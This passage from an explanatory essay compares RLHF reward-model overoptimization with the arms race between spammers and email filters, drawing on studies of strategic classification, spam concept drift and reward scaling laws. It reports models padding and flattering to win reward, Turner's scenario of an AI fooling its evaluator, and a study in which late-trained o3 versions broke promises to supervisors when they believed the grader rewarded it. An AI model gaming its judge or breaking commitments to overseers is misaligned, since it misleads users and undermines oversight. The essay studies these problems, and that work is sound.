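The first two views differ on whether the judge can keep up with the policy, but both treat the policy as an opponent. The third view drops that assumption because a model in training, unlike a spammer, has no fixed message to get past the judge. A spammer selling fake pills has to get the same offer past every new filter. If a model's wrong answer gets a low reward, the model can get a higher one by answering correctly.

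### What a spammer has to keep

Disguise has a price for spammers, because a message that looks innocent enough to pass may no longer sell anything. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, describe this trade-off as a game. The attacker chooses an attack v, such as the wording of an email, and receives

R(v) − c if the classifier detects the attack, or R(v) if it doesn't,

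where R(v) is what the attack earns and c is the cost of detection. (The attacker keeps the earnings either way, because detection often comes late. A malicious app may have made money before the app store removes it.)

Suppose a blunt sales pitch earns 10, a vague one earns 6, and detection costs 8. If the filter catches 90% of the blunt messages and 20% of the vague ones, the blunt pitch is worth 10 − 7.2 = 2.8 on average and the vague one 6 − 1.6 = 4.4. The spammer will choose the vague pitch, even though it earns 4 less before detection costs.

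Dritsoula and colleagues conclude that the defender should switch at random among a few simple rules, each of which flags any attack that would earn more than a certain amount. For email, this suggests looking for whatever the spammer must include, such as a link to the shop.

A language model can improve its answer, so some of the pressure to score well may lead to better answers. But unlike spam, a padded or flattering answer doesn't have to lead the reader anywhere, so there is nothing like the link that every such answer must contain and that a judge could look for.

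Spam has also influenced how researchers think about gaming of all kinds. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that early models of people responding to a classifier, including models of spam detection, assumed that any effort to influence its decision was undesirable. That assumption is reasonable for spam but not for one of their examples, a restaurant on a review site. The restaurant can pay for fake reviews or visits, but it can also serve better food, which brings in real reviews and customers.

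### The point at which padding pays better

In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019), Miller, Milli and Hardt use cause and effect to distinguish gaming from improvement. A change made in response to a judge is improvement if it raises the true quality, and gaming if it raises only the score. They assume that people choose the change with the largest gain in score after subtracting its cost.

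Take a writer who has one hour to raise an answer's reward. Correcting a factual error adds 2 points. A paragraph of padding adds 0.5 points and takes five minutes, so an hour of padding is worth 6 points. The best use of the hour depends on how long it takes to correct an error:

| Time to correct one error | Points per hour from corrections | Points per hour from padding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
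| 10 minutes | 12 | 6 | Correct errors |
| 20 minutes | 6 | 6 | No difference |
| 30 minutes | 4 | 6 | Pad |

A correction is worth four times as much as a paragraph of padding, so the writer switches to padding once a correction takes more than four times as long. In general, the switch comes when the ratio of the times equals the ratio of the rewards.

The developer can move this break-even point. If a length penalty cuts the reward for padding to 0.25, a correction is worth the effort until it takes eight times as long as padding. The developer can get the same effect by adding a second check that only correct answers pass and that gives another 2 points per correction.

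Padding may also have diminishing returns. If each new paragraph adds half as many points as the one before, the second earns only 3 points per hour. A writer who needs 30 minutes per correction would then add one paragraph of padding and spend the remaining time correcting errors.

Time doesn't count against a model in policy training, but the KL penalty does. The penalty for making the model do something every time is β · log(1/p), where p is the fraction of the time it did so before. This is 2.3β for something the model did in one answer out of ten, and 9.2β for something it did once in 10,000. So if a model used to pad a tenth of its answers and solve a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the penalty for always solving that problem is four times the penalty for always padding. With the writer's rewards, the better choice switches between solving and padding at almost exactly this point.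 For a problem that the model used to solve one time in ten, the two penalties are equal and the correct answer is clearly the better choice.

Unlike the writer, who has to choose because the hour is limited, the policy can do more of both under the KL penalty. If the rewards for correctness and padding are additive, training can make a model both more accurate and more long-winded. An increase in padding therefore doesn't by itself show that the answers got worse.

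### When rewarding a cue improves the answer

Even a judge that sees only a cue can sometimes cause improvement. Miller and colleagues imagine a software company that rates job applicants by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who contribute just to impress the company will still improve. But contributing to impress the company is gaming if contributions only reflect skill people already have.

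In their mathematical example, preparation affects skill, and skill affects a sign, which is all the judge sees. The applicant can work on the preparation or directly on the sign. A number C₁₂ is negative if each kind of work makes the other easier, and positive if each makes the other harder. The average change in skill is −C₁₂. If C₁₂ is −0.75, skill rises by 0.75 on average, although the judge never measures it. If C₁₂ is 0, the applicant only fakes the sign. If C₁₂ is 0.75, skill falls by 0.75 on average.

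Rewarding a cue in chatbot answers could make the answers better or worse. If writing out the steps of a calculation helps a model get the result right, a reward model that simply gives higher scores to answers that show steps will improve the model's answers. Rewarding agreement with the user probably makes answers worse, because a model can't both agree with a user who is wrong and give the correct answer.

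Developers would have to know which cues cause quality and which are only signs of it, and that is difficult. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a judge that leads to improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause quality. Raters' comparisons don't show this directly, because the features of preferred answers may be only signs of quality.

### Who owns the judge, and who knows the truth

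Google can't make spammers stop, but the developer of a language model owns both the model and the judge, and can end the training, increase the KL penalty or go back to an earlier version. The developer can also examine the judge before training. Wang and Huang point out that the usual tools for training neural networks can calculate how much the reward changes when an aspect of the answer changes slightly. This makes language models the easier case, provided the developer knows when to stop. The reward can't show when to stop, because it keeps rising while training exploits a flaw, so the developer's advantage depends on having a good outside measure of quality.

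Spammers also get much less feedback from their judge than a policy does. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's model to people who may not fully understand the classifier or how the features affect one another. Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that keeping a judge secret is a lasting defense, because people can learn about it from its decisions. In RLHF, nothing is hidden from the training process. Detailed scores help it find both exploitable cues and better answers faster, so this difference mostly magnifies whatever the reward model already scores highly.

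A spammer can stop once the message gets through, since extra good words bring no further benefit. Policy training has no such threshold, so it continues to favor a change as long as the extra reward exceeds the penalty. This can take the policy to scores far above those of any answer the raters saw, where the reward model has the least evidence. In this respect, RLHF is harder than spam filtering.

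Recipients usually recognize spam, but raters may never learn that an answer was wrong. This is probably the most serious disadvantage of RLHF compared with email, and it gets worse as tasks get more complicated. Wang and Huang assume that each tool an AI system uses adds at least one thing to check, and that pairs of tools can add more. If every pair does, a system with 10 tools has at least 55 things to check and one with 20 tools has at least 210. A developer who doubled both the tools and the checks would then cover a much smaller share of what could go wrong. We don't know how many pairs matter in practice, but raters clearly can't check everything in a long piece of work.

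### Does a trained model look for the judge's mistakes?

Spammers know what they are selling and plan ways around the filter. A model can become more flattering without any intention to deceive, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Such a model won't deliberately work around a developer's fix, which is reassuring. But a reader who believes a wrong answer is just as misinformed as if someone had meant to mislead them.

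In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner builds a broader argument on this difference. Turner criticizes a common plan for making AI safe, which is to find a score that captures what people want, train the AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that score. Turner argues that this needlessly creates an opponent. If people want an AI to make diamonds, but it cares only about how many diamonds an evaluator thinks it will make, it has a reason to fool the evaluator. Turner is 95% confident that any such evaluation has flaws that a very capable AI could exploit.

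An AI that cares about the diamonds themselves has no reason to exploit the evaluator's flaws, because fooling the evaluator doesn't produce any diamonds. Turner compares the training signal to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. In his view, the evaluator has to be good enough to give the model the right aims, but it doesn't have to withstand a determined search for its mistakes. His main evidence is that people come to care about many things without a flawless evaluator in their heads.

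The main reply is that a flawed judge can give a model the wrong aims even if the model never looks for flaws. If raters mistake some pictures of diamonds for real diamonds, training will reward the model for making such pictures. Wherever the judge's verdict differs from true quality, behavior that follows the verdict gets more reward, so training strengthens it.

This reply is convincing for padding and flattery, the cues that matter most here. A language model already does both some of the time before RLHF begins, so training can reward them without anyone or anything searching for them. Turner's argument is more reassuring about unusual tricks that a model would have to seek out.

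Recent evidence suggests that some models do take into account what their judge rewards. This is hard to test, because a model that follows the judge and a model that does what its developers want behave the same way whenever the judge rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told the two apart by changing what models believed. They made two copies each of versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader (the automated process that scores the model's work) rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy on documents stating the reverse.

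The copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training on average across 14 coding tests, though the trend varied from test to test. In a separate experiment, researchers studied a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that had learned to cheat on tests for reward. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behavior by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

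These results count against the strongest form of Turner's claim, that training won't make models care much about reward. They don't refute it, because Højmark and colleagues can't tell whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The researchers also agree with Turner that a model can earn high rewards without any concept of reward. The o3 training they studied focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results may not apply to RLHF with human raters. Still, the late version of o3 resembled a spammer more than the early version did, because its behavior depended more on what it believed would get a good score.

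### The closest match

The best match for RLHF in the history of spam is an honest website owner trying to rank higher in search, like the recipe writers who padded their pages. Such a writer can improve the recipe or just lengthen the page, without intending to deceive anyone, and a reader may never learn that a better recipe was available. The main difference is that a model in RLHF gets more feedback, and in that respect it is closer to Lowd and Meek's spammer with an unlimited supply of test messages.

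Email spam becomes the better comparison when the model can't produce the right answer, because its content is then almost as fixed as the spammer's. The same is true if the model can produce the right answer but raters consistently prefer a wrong one.

The first and third views therefore make similar predictions about questions that are too hard for the model or its raters, but different predictions about the rest. If the third view is right, accuracy on tasks that the model can do and raters can check should keep rising with the reward, even if the answers also become longer or more flattering. If accuracy on those tasks stalls or falls while the reward keeps rising, the model is not giving correct answers that it could have given, and the comparison with spammers is better than the third view implies.

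## How fast email filters lose accuracy as spam adapts

On all three views, a filter that nobody updates will eventually get worse. The second view holds only if this happens slowly enough for retraining to keep up. Researchers can test this directly because they have kept old filters and old spam, and can run a filter from one year on the mail of another. How fast a filter gets worse depends on what kind it is. Rules written to catch particular tricks became outdated within a year or two, but filters trained on a person's whole mailbox were still accurate after seven to ten months.

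### Old rules on new spam

SpamAssassin has hundreds of hand-written rules that each check for one sign of spam, such as a misspelling of "Viagra". Each rule that matches a message contributes to its score, and a total above 5 normally counts as spam. The developers keep replacing these rules. Across six main releases from October 2002 to June 2009, each new release dropped between 26% and 53% of the previous one's rules.

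In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran all six releases on 2,223,353 spam messages that decoy addresses had collected between 1998 and 2010. They turned off blacklists and other checks that depend on outside information, because old copies of that information were often missing. This left the rules about a message's text and headers (the lines that record its sender, subject, date and route).

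For every release except the 2009 one, the number of newly added rules that matched the average message in a given year peaked around the year of the release and then fell. The 2009 release had been out for just eight months when the data ended.

They also checked which of the six releases matched the most rules in each message. Version 3.2.0, released in January 2007, was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Another release could match more rules in a message that version 3.2.0 still caught, so this drop doesn't mean that its accuracy fell by half.

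A better guide to accuracy comes from sorting the messages into four groups according to which releases caught them:

| Group of spam | Share of all spam | Caught by 2002 release | Caught by 2005 release | Caught by 2007 release | Caught by 2009 release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Classical" spam, such as undisguised drug ads | 41% | 57% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Became common around 2004 | 36% | 7% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
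| Grew from 2007 | 12% | 18% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Mostly from before 2002 | 11% | 17% | 2% | 33% | 0% |
| All four, weighted by size | 100% | 30% | 44% | 80% | 87% |

The rules were good at recognizing spam like what their developers had already seen, but the 2002 release caught only 7% of the spam that became common two years later, and the 2007 release caught almost none of the next wave. The researchers couldn't measure how much legitimate mail each release would have blocked because they had none to test.

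Old kinds of spam kept circulating after new kinds appeared. In 2010, the newest rules were the best match for about 60% of messages, while version 3.2.0 was best for more than 15% and even older releases were best for others. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers used old mailing software or still believed in old tricks. A filter that focuses on the latest spam can therefore start missing older kinds, as the 2009 release did with the group from before 2002. The researchers recommend combining old and new filters.

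Regular updates seem to have made up for most of the accuracy that filters lose as spam adapts. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, an undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, found no substantial change in SpamAssassin's effectiveness over two years in which both the filter and spam evolved.

### Tricks that disappear and tricks that last

Spammers keep using some techniques even after filters can detect them. *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (Pu and Webb, 2006), an earlier study of SpamAssassin's rules, called this coexistence, and called it extinction when spammers abandoned a technique.

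Their example of extinction is HTML obfuscation, in which spammers use formatting code to hide a message's words from the filter but not from the reader. The technique became popular in 2003 and then slowly declined. Their example of coexistence is the use of characters that the email standard doesn't allow in a subject line. SpamAssassin began checking for these in 2003, but the share of spam using them rose from 1% before the rule to 5% afterward, and it fell only after 2008.

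Guerra and colleagues made the same before-and-after comparison for many other rules:

| What the rule looks for | Share of spam before the rule | Share of spam after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Sender's address ending in numbers | 19% | 6% |
| Subject line in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Drug name in the sender's name | 1% | 8% |
| Sending computer named after its numeric address | 2% | 9% |

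Half of the ten most persistent signs of spam that the researchers list concern how the sending computer introduces itself to the mail server. These signs probably lasted because so much spam came from hijacked home computers, which spammers couldn't replace as easily as they could stop writing subject lines in capitals.

Irwin and Friedman (2008), in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated Pu and Webb's analysis on 169,274 spam messages sent to a private mail server and about 3,000 school users. They followed each SpamAssassin test from month to month and sorted the results into the same patterns:

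| Pattern | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 48% | 51% |
| Coexistence | 13% | 31% |
| Mixed or highly variable | 39% | 18% |

Both studies found that about half of the signs of spam died out, but this agreement is weaker than it looks. Pu and Webb hadn't published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman had to write their own. Under their criteria, a sign that never appeared could count as extinct, and one that happened to be missing in the final month couldn't count as coexisting. The two studies also used different versions of SpamAssassin. Their results don't show that filters drove half of all tricks out of use.

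### Filters that learn from a whole mailbox

A statistical filter doesn't depend on any one trick. Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, tested how long such a filter stays useful without retraining. They used the mail of two people, one who received 160,000 messages in eight months and another who received about 207,000 in eleven. Their filter was a logistic regression that learned a weight for every sequence of four characters, so it could pick up fragments of words, addresses and formatting code.

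They always tested the filter on the most recent month of mail. They first trained it on the month just before that, then on progressively older months. Every version therefore faced the same test, and only the age of its training mail differed. They measured errors as 1-AUC, as in the TREC tests:

| Mailbox | What the filter read | Error with recent training mail | Error with the oldest training mail |
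|---|---|---|---|
| First | Whole message | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| First | Body only | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Second | Whole message | 0.015% | 0.025% |
| Second | Body only | 0.02% | 0.1% |

The oldest training mail was about seven months old for the first mailbox and ten for the second. In the first mailbox, training on six-month-old mail gave an error of 0.2%, twice the error from training on seven-month-old mail, so part of the change must be noise. In the second, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.005% to 0.05% for training mail of any age, so the small increase may not be real. Even with a 0.2% error, the filter would correctly pick out the spam from a pair of one spam and one legitimate message 998 times in 1,000. But a mail provider would care about a tenfold increase in errors.

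In the second mailbox, the filter lost accuracy faster when it could read only the body. Martins da Cruz and Cormack suggest that spammers kept changing the text to get past filters but still sent it through the same kind of network of hijacked computers, which left similar traces in the headers. The body was also much less informative in the first mailbox, possibly because the first person's legitimate mail was mostly in English, like most spam, while the second person received a mix of English and French.

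The results for rules and statistical filters are compatible. Suppose a spam message contains 40 clues that each add 0.2 to its log-odds, for a total of 8. If spammers remove ten of those clues, the total is still 6, well above Graham's threshold of 2.2, but a hand-written rule that looks for one of the ten will no longer match. SpamAssassin also adds up its rules' scores, but it had only a few hundred rules, and the average message matched only a handful of the new ones in any release.

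However, the spammers who sent mail to these mailboxes were trying to get past the filters people were using, not this research filter. Lowd and Meek's attacker could send test messages to the filter itself, and with enough of them, adding 30 good words got half of the blocked spam past either of their filters. Policy training is closer to that attack, so we can't use the slow decline in accuracy on these two mailboxes to predict how long a reward model will stay accurate.

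### Does spam change quickly?

Spam may also change more slowly than is commonly believed. Terry Sullivan (2003), in *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group*, reported on a study that tested this belief using about 2,500 spam messages spanning two and a half years. Sullivan found that spam changed "*very* slowly", and that the nearest thing to volatility was long stable periods broken by short bursts of change.

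According to Guerra and colleagues, Sullivan recorded which SpamAssassin rules matched each message, then used principal component analysis, which summarizes many features in a few combined ones. Two combined features captured 86% of the information. One accounted for 70% and stayed the same over time, while the other accounted for 16% and changed.

The messages came from Thomas Juntunen's collection of all the spam he had received since late 2000. Using one person's spam may matter less than it seems, since Sullivan found in a separate comparison that different people get "pretty much the same spam". A bigger limitation is that the 70% measures how messages differ from one another, not how well a filter catches them. A filter that relies mainly on the part that changes can fail quickly even though most of spam stays the same.

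Over longer periods, the evidence is mixed. Bhuthegowda (2018), in *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, trained word-based filters on spam from single years and tested them on spam from every year between 2000 and 2016. The filter trained on spam from 2000 lost accuracy rapidly after 2001. The filters trained on spam from 2005, 2010 and 2015 did well on nearly all years, including earlier ones. The training set for 2000 was far smaller, which may explain part of the difference.

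But all the legitimate mail in this experiment came from the energy company Enron, mostly from 2000 and 2001. The filters could do well just by learning what Enron's mail looked like. The names "dave" and "daren" were among the most useful signs of legitimate mail, and the signs of spam included character encodings that Enron's employees may never have used. The experiment probably makes filters look more durable than they would be in a real inbox.

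### When a filter learns the date

Replacing some of a filter's old training mail with new mail can make the filter less accurate. When Martins da Cruz and Cormack trained a filter on recent spam and older legitimate mail from the first mailbox, it made more errors than when all of the training mail was old. It caught nearly all the spam but also blocked a large share of the legitimate messages, even when the legitimate training mail was only a month or two older than the spam.

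The filter had learned to use a message's age as an easier way to tell spam from legitimate mail. All of the recent messages in its training mail were spam, so it treated any sign that a message was recent as evidence of spam. It therefore blocked the legitimate messages in the test, which were also recent. When the researchers combined old spam with recent legitimate mail, the filter made the opposite mistake and let spam through.

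To find out which clues to a message's age the filter was using, the researchers trained it to distinguish new messages from old ones and looked at the features with the most weight. These included server names, software version numbers, message IDs generated from the time, and the time-zone code for daylight saving time. Removing only the explicit dates made no measurable difference, because the other clues revealed a message's age just as well. Removing all the headers solved the problem but made the filter much less accurate, because they contained some of its best evidence.

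Removing only the signs of age worked best. With those signs removed, a filter for the first mailbox trained on old spam and recent legitimate mail did nearly as well as one trained entirely on recent mail, and much better than one trained entirely on old mail. So most of the original loss of accuracy there came from changes in the *legitimate* mail. In the second mailbox, which kind of mail was old mattered less, and for much of the period old spam reduced accuracy more than old legitimate mail did.

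Adding new examples while keeping the old ones also worked best when the new examples included both spam and legitimate mail. With only new spam, the filter caught more spam but blocked more legitimate mail, and with only new legitimate mail, it blocked less legitimate mail but missed more spam. A mail provider that updates its filter only from spam reports could therefore end up blocking more legitimate mail.

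### Phishing links from 2016 to 2024

A more recent study found much larger losses. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, trained programs to recognize phishing links, which lead to fake websites that steal passwords or other personal information. The programs looked only at features of the link, such as its domain, its digits and whether it redirected to another address. The researchers took about 10,000 links from each of four datasets, which covered the years from 2016 to 2024. Their best program, a random forest, combines the votes of 100 decision trees. It caught the following shares of phishing links:

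| Training links | Tested on the same year | Tested on 2019 | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 86.3% | 56.2% | 65.9% | 56.9% |
| 2019 | 83.1% | – | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 2021 | 78.4% | – | – | 68.9% |

The program trained on 2016 links also mistakenly flagged a larger share of legitimate links from later years. Its false alarm rate was 10.8% on 2016 links and between 19% and 33% on later ones.

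Time alone doesn't explain this well. If phishing had steadily moved away from its 2016 form, the program should have done worse on 2021 links than on 2019 links, but it did better. The four datasets came from different repositories, which may have collected different kinds of links. Fernando and Komninos also used three other datasets, each collected over one to three years. When they trained the random forest on the earlier links in each dataset and tested it on the later ones, it caught between 94% and 97% of the phishing. The change of source therefore probably caused some of the large drop in the main test.

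A second check recovered much of the loss by comparing each link with known phishing and legitimate links. If a link is closer to the group that the random forest did not choose, the check reverses the decision. With this check, the program trained on 2016 links caught 74% to 75% of phishing in each of the later years, with fewer false alarms.

### Adaptation or ordinary change

Researchers call a change in what a filter has to classify *concept drift*. If x stands for the features of a message and y for its correct label, the filter learns from examples of the joint probability

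P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

and either factor can change. P(x) changes when a kind of message becomes more or less common, for example when spammers move from dental plans to software. P(y | x) changes when the same features come to mean something else. The good word attack does this by making innocent words less reliable evidence of legitimate mail.

The formula doesn't show why the change happened. *A Case-Based Technique for Tracking Concept Drift in Spam Filtering* attributes it to spammers trying to get around filters, but a lot of change would happen without any filters. Microsoft's *How long does a spam run last, anyways?* (2006) says spam campaigns usually last about a week. Spam about current news goes out of date whether or not a filter blocks it. One campaign, with the subject line "Dan Rather must be fired!", followed a scandal about the American news anchor in September 2004 and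 ended after nine days.

Spammers also adapt to the services people use. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2013) found that messages imitating account notices from social networks became more common as the networks grew. Legitimate mail also changes. In one of Martins da Cruz and Cormack's tests, 26 of the 60 legitimate messages that the filter blocked were newsletters the recipient had subscribed to during the study, from CNN, *The New York Times* and two other news organizations.

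Guerra and colleagues attribute the decline after each SpamAssassin release to spammers noticing the new rules and changing their tactics. This is plausible, but developers write rules for tricks that are common at the time, and many of those tricks would have become less common anyway, just as this year's most popular songs will be less popular next year. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare tricks that had a rule with equally common tricks that didn't, which is impossible in a study based only on SpamAssassin's rules.

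Spammers' use of HTML obfuscation began to fall at the end of 2003, but SpamAssassin's rules against it first appeared in version 3.0.0, in June 2004, so that release can't have started the decline. Other filters may have caught the obfuscation sooner.

The best sign of adaptation in this data is a trick that comes back once filters stop checking for it. In 2010, the share of spam that best matched the 2007 rules rose again. Guerra and colleagues think spammers may have realized that the newer release was worse at detecting these messages. But ordinary changes in fashion could also bring back an old kind of spam, so even this isn't conclusive.

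Policy training removes much of this uncertainty. Developers can keep the prompts and the reward model fixed while the policy changes, so any loss in the reward model's accuracy on the policy's answers comes from changes in the policy, not from news, fashion or new subscriptions.

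## How fast reward models lose accuracy, and what retraining restores

A reward model loses accuracy when a policy trains against it, because the policy's answers become less and less like the ones the raters compared. Unlike an email filter, it can keep its accuracy if nobody trains against it, at least until people start asking different questions. Overoptimization is therefore a kind of detection decay that depends on how far the policy has moved, and hardly at all on how much time has passed.

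Researchers usually measure this movement by the KL divergence, in units called nats. At 10 nats, a typical answer from the trained policy is about 22,000 times (e^10) as likely as it was before training. The ratio is this large because it combines the changes for every token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. If each token in a 200-token answer becomes on average 2.7 times as likely, the total is 200 nats.

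### The rise and fall of quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes with this distance. Having people judge every policy at every stage would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model in place of raters. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers improved.

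They optimized with reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the policy itself, but choosing among more answers has a similar effect to moving further from it. Its KL divergence from the policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

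One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model clearly makes mistakes too, and results for a single prompt are erratic.

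Averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold reward R is

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

R starts at zero, and α and β are numbers fitted to the results for each proxy. A larger α makes quality rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

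To see how the best-of-n curve works, take α = 0.8 and β = 0.16, which are invented values that keep the arithmetic simple:

| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Answers to choose from | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 0.96 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.64 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, where it is α²/(4β) = 1. Choosing among just six answers brings almost two thirds of that gain. Past the peak, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers, the proxy score keeps rising but the answers get worse, and by d = 5 the gain is gone. A better proxy, with half the β and the same α, would have a peak twice as far away and twice as high.

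The curve for reinforcement learning has a similar shape but spans about ten times as much KL, according to Lambert in *Lecture 9*. So no number of nats is safe for every method. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the results were much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

### What makes a reward model last longer

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't improve the gold reward, while training on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially.

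The size of the policy made less difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance. This is mildly reassuring if you expect more capable models to exploit a reward model faster, though Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. They also found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. It kept the policy from moving too far but didn't improve the answers at any given distance.

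Independent, normally distributed errors like those in Yudkowsky's example can't explain why quality falls, since a higher score would still mean higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

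### The same curve with real raters

The first evidence that people's preferences follow this pattern came two years earlier. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts. They optimized a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the ones the original posters had supplied.

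Raters liked the summaries better after light optimization against the reward model, but liked them less and less as optimization continued, although the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually the model's predictions were negatively correlated with raters' preferences.

This was a deliberate stress test. The team optimized its finished models less heavily, and raters preferred the largest model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, even after the researchers adjusted for length. A reward model that fails badly under heavy optimization can still be useful under moderate optimization.

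A judge can also lose accuracy when nobody trains against it. ROUGE, an automatic metric, scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. It agreed with raters on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models trained only on examples. For summaries from a model trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance. On those summaries, Stiennon and colleagues' reward models still agreed with raters 62% of the time.

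Anthropic tried a cheaper way to detect overoptimization, which Lambert describes in *Over Optimization*. Its researchers split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimized a policy against the first model and used the second to check the results. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This method catches errors peculiar to one reward model, but it misses mistakes that raters make consistently, because both models learn them.

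### How far more comparisons can take a policy

A developer who wants to optimize harder could simply buy more comparisons at the start. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much that helps. They repeated the gold-model experiment on a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. According to their theory, the greatest possible gain grows roughly in proportion to

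√ min( log M, K )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. While K is smaller than log M, moving the policy further can still improve it. Once K is larger, there isn't enough information in the comparisons to guide the policy any further, and it risks overoptimization.

Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6. If we ignore the constants in the theory, 500 times as much data justifies only about twice the KL divergence and raises the possible gain by about 40%.

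The peaks that Aouad and colleagues measured fit this formula closely, even with enough added noise to reverse a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a formula using log M instead of its square root fit almost as well, but returns diminish quickly under both formulas. The researchers used best-of-n sampling and a mathematical approximation of the ideal policy, so they haven't yet shown that the same limit applies to a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

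The theory also assumes that someone chooses all the comparisons before knowing which answers will matter. Retraining adds labels for the answers the policy has since learned to give, where the reward model is most likely to be wrong.

### Four rounds of retraining

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict what retraining would achieve. If a policy covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold reward becomes

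R(d) = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k)

The predicted gold reward after k rounds is k times the gold reward from a single round of length d/k. If one round can reach a gold reward of 1, four rounds can reach 4. The prediction assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances covered in the rounds add up.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment with a policy of 410 million parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared answers that the latest policy gave to 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained a new proxy, usually with 70 million parameters, on the resulting labels, then trained the policy against that proxy.

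In the first round, the gold reward collapsed and became negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances, whichever of three methods the researchers used to combine old and new comparisons. Training each proxy on all the comparisons so far worked best. Using only the latest 1,000 worked less well, but still much better than the first round, when the proxy also learned from 1,000. So the fresh comparisons were more useful than the same number of original ones.

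Martins da Cruz and Cormack's email filter also did best when it kept its old training mail. Old comparisons presumably help a reward model because, without them, a policy could return to tricks that no longer appear in the training data.

Gains in Wolf and colleagues' experiment shrank after three rounds, whereas the formula predicts equal gains in every round, and a small gap between the proxy and gold rewards remained after four. The best results also came from resetting the policy to its original starting point before each round, so the distances didn't accumulate.

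When each round continued from the previous policy instead, the average gold reward didn't get above zero in the third or fourth round, even though the reward models had learned from newer answers. Retraining can improve the reward model without fixing a policy that has already learned to exploit the old one. Blending the previous policy with its starting point allowed a steady recovery on average, but failed in the worst cases.

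### When retraining reinforces a mistake

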